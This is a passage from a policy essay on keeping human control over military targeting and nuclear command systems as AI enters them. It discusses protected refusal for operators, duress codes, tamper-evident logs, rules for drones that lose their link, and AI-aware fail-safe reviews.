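Operators could have a right of protected refusal, which would let them pause a strike and refer it to a superior without punishment unless they acted in bad faith. Suppose an analyst values stopping a wrongful strike at B, expects a personal penalty of C for pausing a proper one, and estimates the chance that the strike is wrong as p. Pausing makes sense to the analyst when pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C). If C is four times B, the analyst pauses only when more than 80% sure that the strike is wrong. If the protection cuts C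 to a quarter of B, the threshold falls to 20%. These values are invented, and they leave out the harm that a mistaken pause may do to others. But without looking at a new photograph, probably nobody could have been more than about 20% sure that the Minab strike was wrong, and looking at one would have settled the question.

A pause is easier to defend than a veto because it leaves the final decision to the elected government, and a commander who overrides the pause does so knowingly and on the record. But an operator who is right to pause can still be overruled.

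The guard at a Minuteman site already has a way to signal that he is acting under threat. Targeting and launch systems could similarly accept a second code that looks normal on the screen but alerts people elsewhere. How the system responds matters more than the code itself, because if the signal freezes the weapon, an enemy can disable it by kidnapping somebody. Silently handing control to another crew would be better. Even then, an operator whose child has been threatened might not risk using the code, and alerting headquarters is useless if the threat comes from there.

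**Tamper-evident logs.** Several bills require records, but a record that a commander can edit is of limited use. A standard method uses a hash, a short number that software computes from a piece of data and that changes if anyone alters the data. The software computes each new hash from the latest entry together with the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If each log entry's hash depends on the one before it, altering an approval changes every later hash. If an inspector general receives a copy of the newest hash each night, the altered log will no longer match those copies. Such a log would show how long each reviewer spent and who opened a warning, both of which remain in dispute after Gaza and Minab. It can't show what a reviewer was thinking or anything that nobody entered. It could help expose an approval quota, but it would also let superiors count approvals more precisely, which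 could help them enforce one.

I would put protected refusal first among these if the aim is to prevent the next Minab,

 and the second reviewer close behind, because a pause achieves little unless someone can check the doubt against other evidence.

### Speed and lost communications

The main military objection is that such checks take time, and a side whose machines wait for approval could lose to one whose machines don't. This objection is strong for missile defence and combat between drones, but weak for strikes on a building that has stood in the same place for years.

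A minimum review time could exempt the same cases that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review. The hard cases fall outside that exemption, such as when a commander wants to hit a mobile launcher that is about to fire. In those cases, the commander could be allowed to shorten the review if he or she gives a reason and it is recorded in the log.

Requirements for human supervision, intervention and manual control all assume a working communications link. A drone that needs approval for each attack cannot attack when the enemy jams its link, which gives the enemy an easy defence. But if the drone may act alone whenever the link fails, jamming removes human control.

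Schiff's bill would sensibly let an uncrewed weapon that loses contact continue against targets a human has already selected, but not choose new ones. The target can be a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. A drone sent against one column could finish its mission under jamming, but it couldn't attack a second column it met on the way. Although armed forces would lose some opportunities under this rule, they would avoid having a weapon pick targets when nobody can stop it.

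In nuclear command, losing contact may mean that the leaders are dead, and any extra reviewer or protected pause could then stop a proper order from getting through. Additions like the five above therefore suit conventional target lists much better than a retaliatory launch. In the nuclear case, they belong earlier, when checking warnings and preparing options.

### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, written by Isabelle Williams in September 2026, argues that pledges of human control are not enough. AI is entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, so it can shape what leaders believe about an attack long before they decide whether to launch. Williams doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has shortened the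 time for decisions so much that they need it to keep up. She adds that most people who build advanced models don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials don't understand the models.

Her argument is convincing as a criticism of the pledges, nearly all of which concern the last step. An alternative is to make the pledges more demanding. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article that proposes five principles for policymakers, argues that phrases such as "meaningful human control" are better because they direct attention to the role the human should play. But the phrase provides no way to check whether control is meaningful, so officials could claim it for almost any system in which a person presses a button.

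Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These reviews are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one at the end of the Cold War, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that people remain central to decisions and that engineers can test the technology adequately. Williams thinks AI may have undermined all three assumptions.

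Such a review could examine problems that a pledge can't address. Reviewers could identify every point where software filters a warning, and check whether two apparently separate sources rely on the same model. They could feed a false AI assessment into an exercise and see who catches it and how long it takes. They could also ask what a launch crew would do if someone held both officers' families hostage, and whether a second crew could take over. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a standard method for assessing AI in nuclear command systems, which would make reviews easier to compare.

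Governments will keep most of the findings from reviews secret, for good reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has acted on them. Reviewers can also only make recommendations, and a model may change between reviews.

The definition also leaves out authenticated orders from a president who has lost his judgment or wants something illegal. A fail-safe review covers a launch by a coerced crew, which is unauthorised, and a launch on a false alarm, which is inadvertent. The president's order is neither accidental nor unauthorised, so reviewers could fulfil their terms of reference without considering the question that ended Major Hering's career, which was how a launch officer could know that an order came from a sane president.
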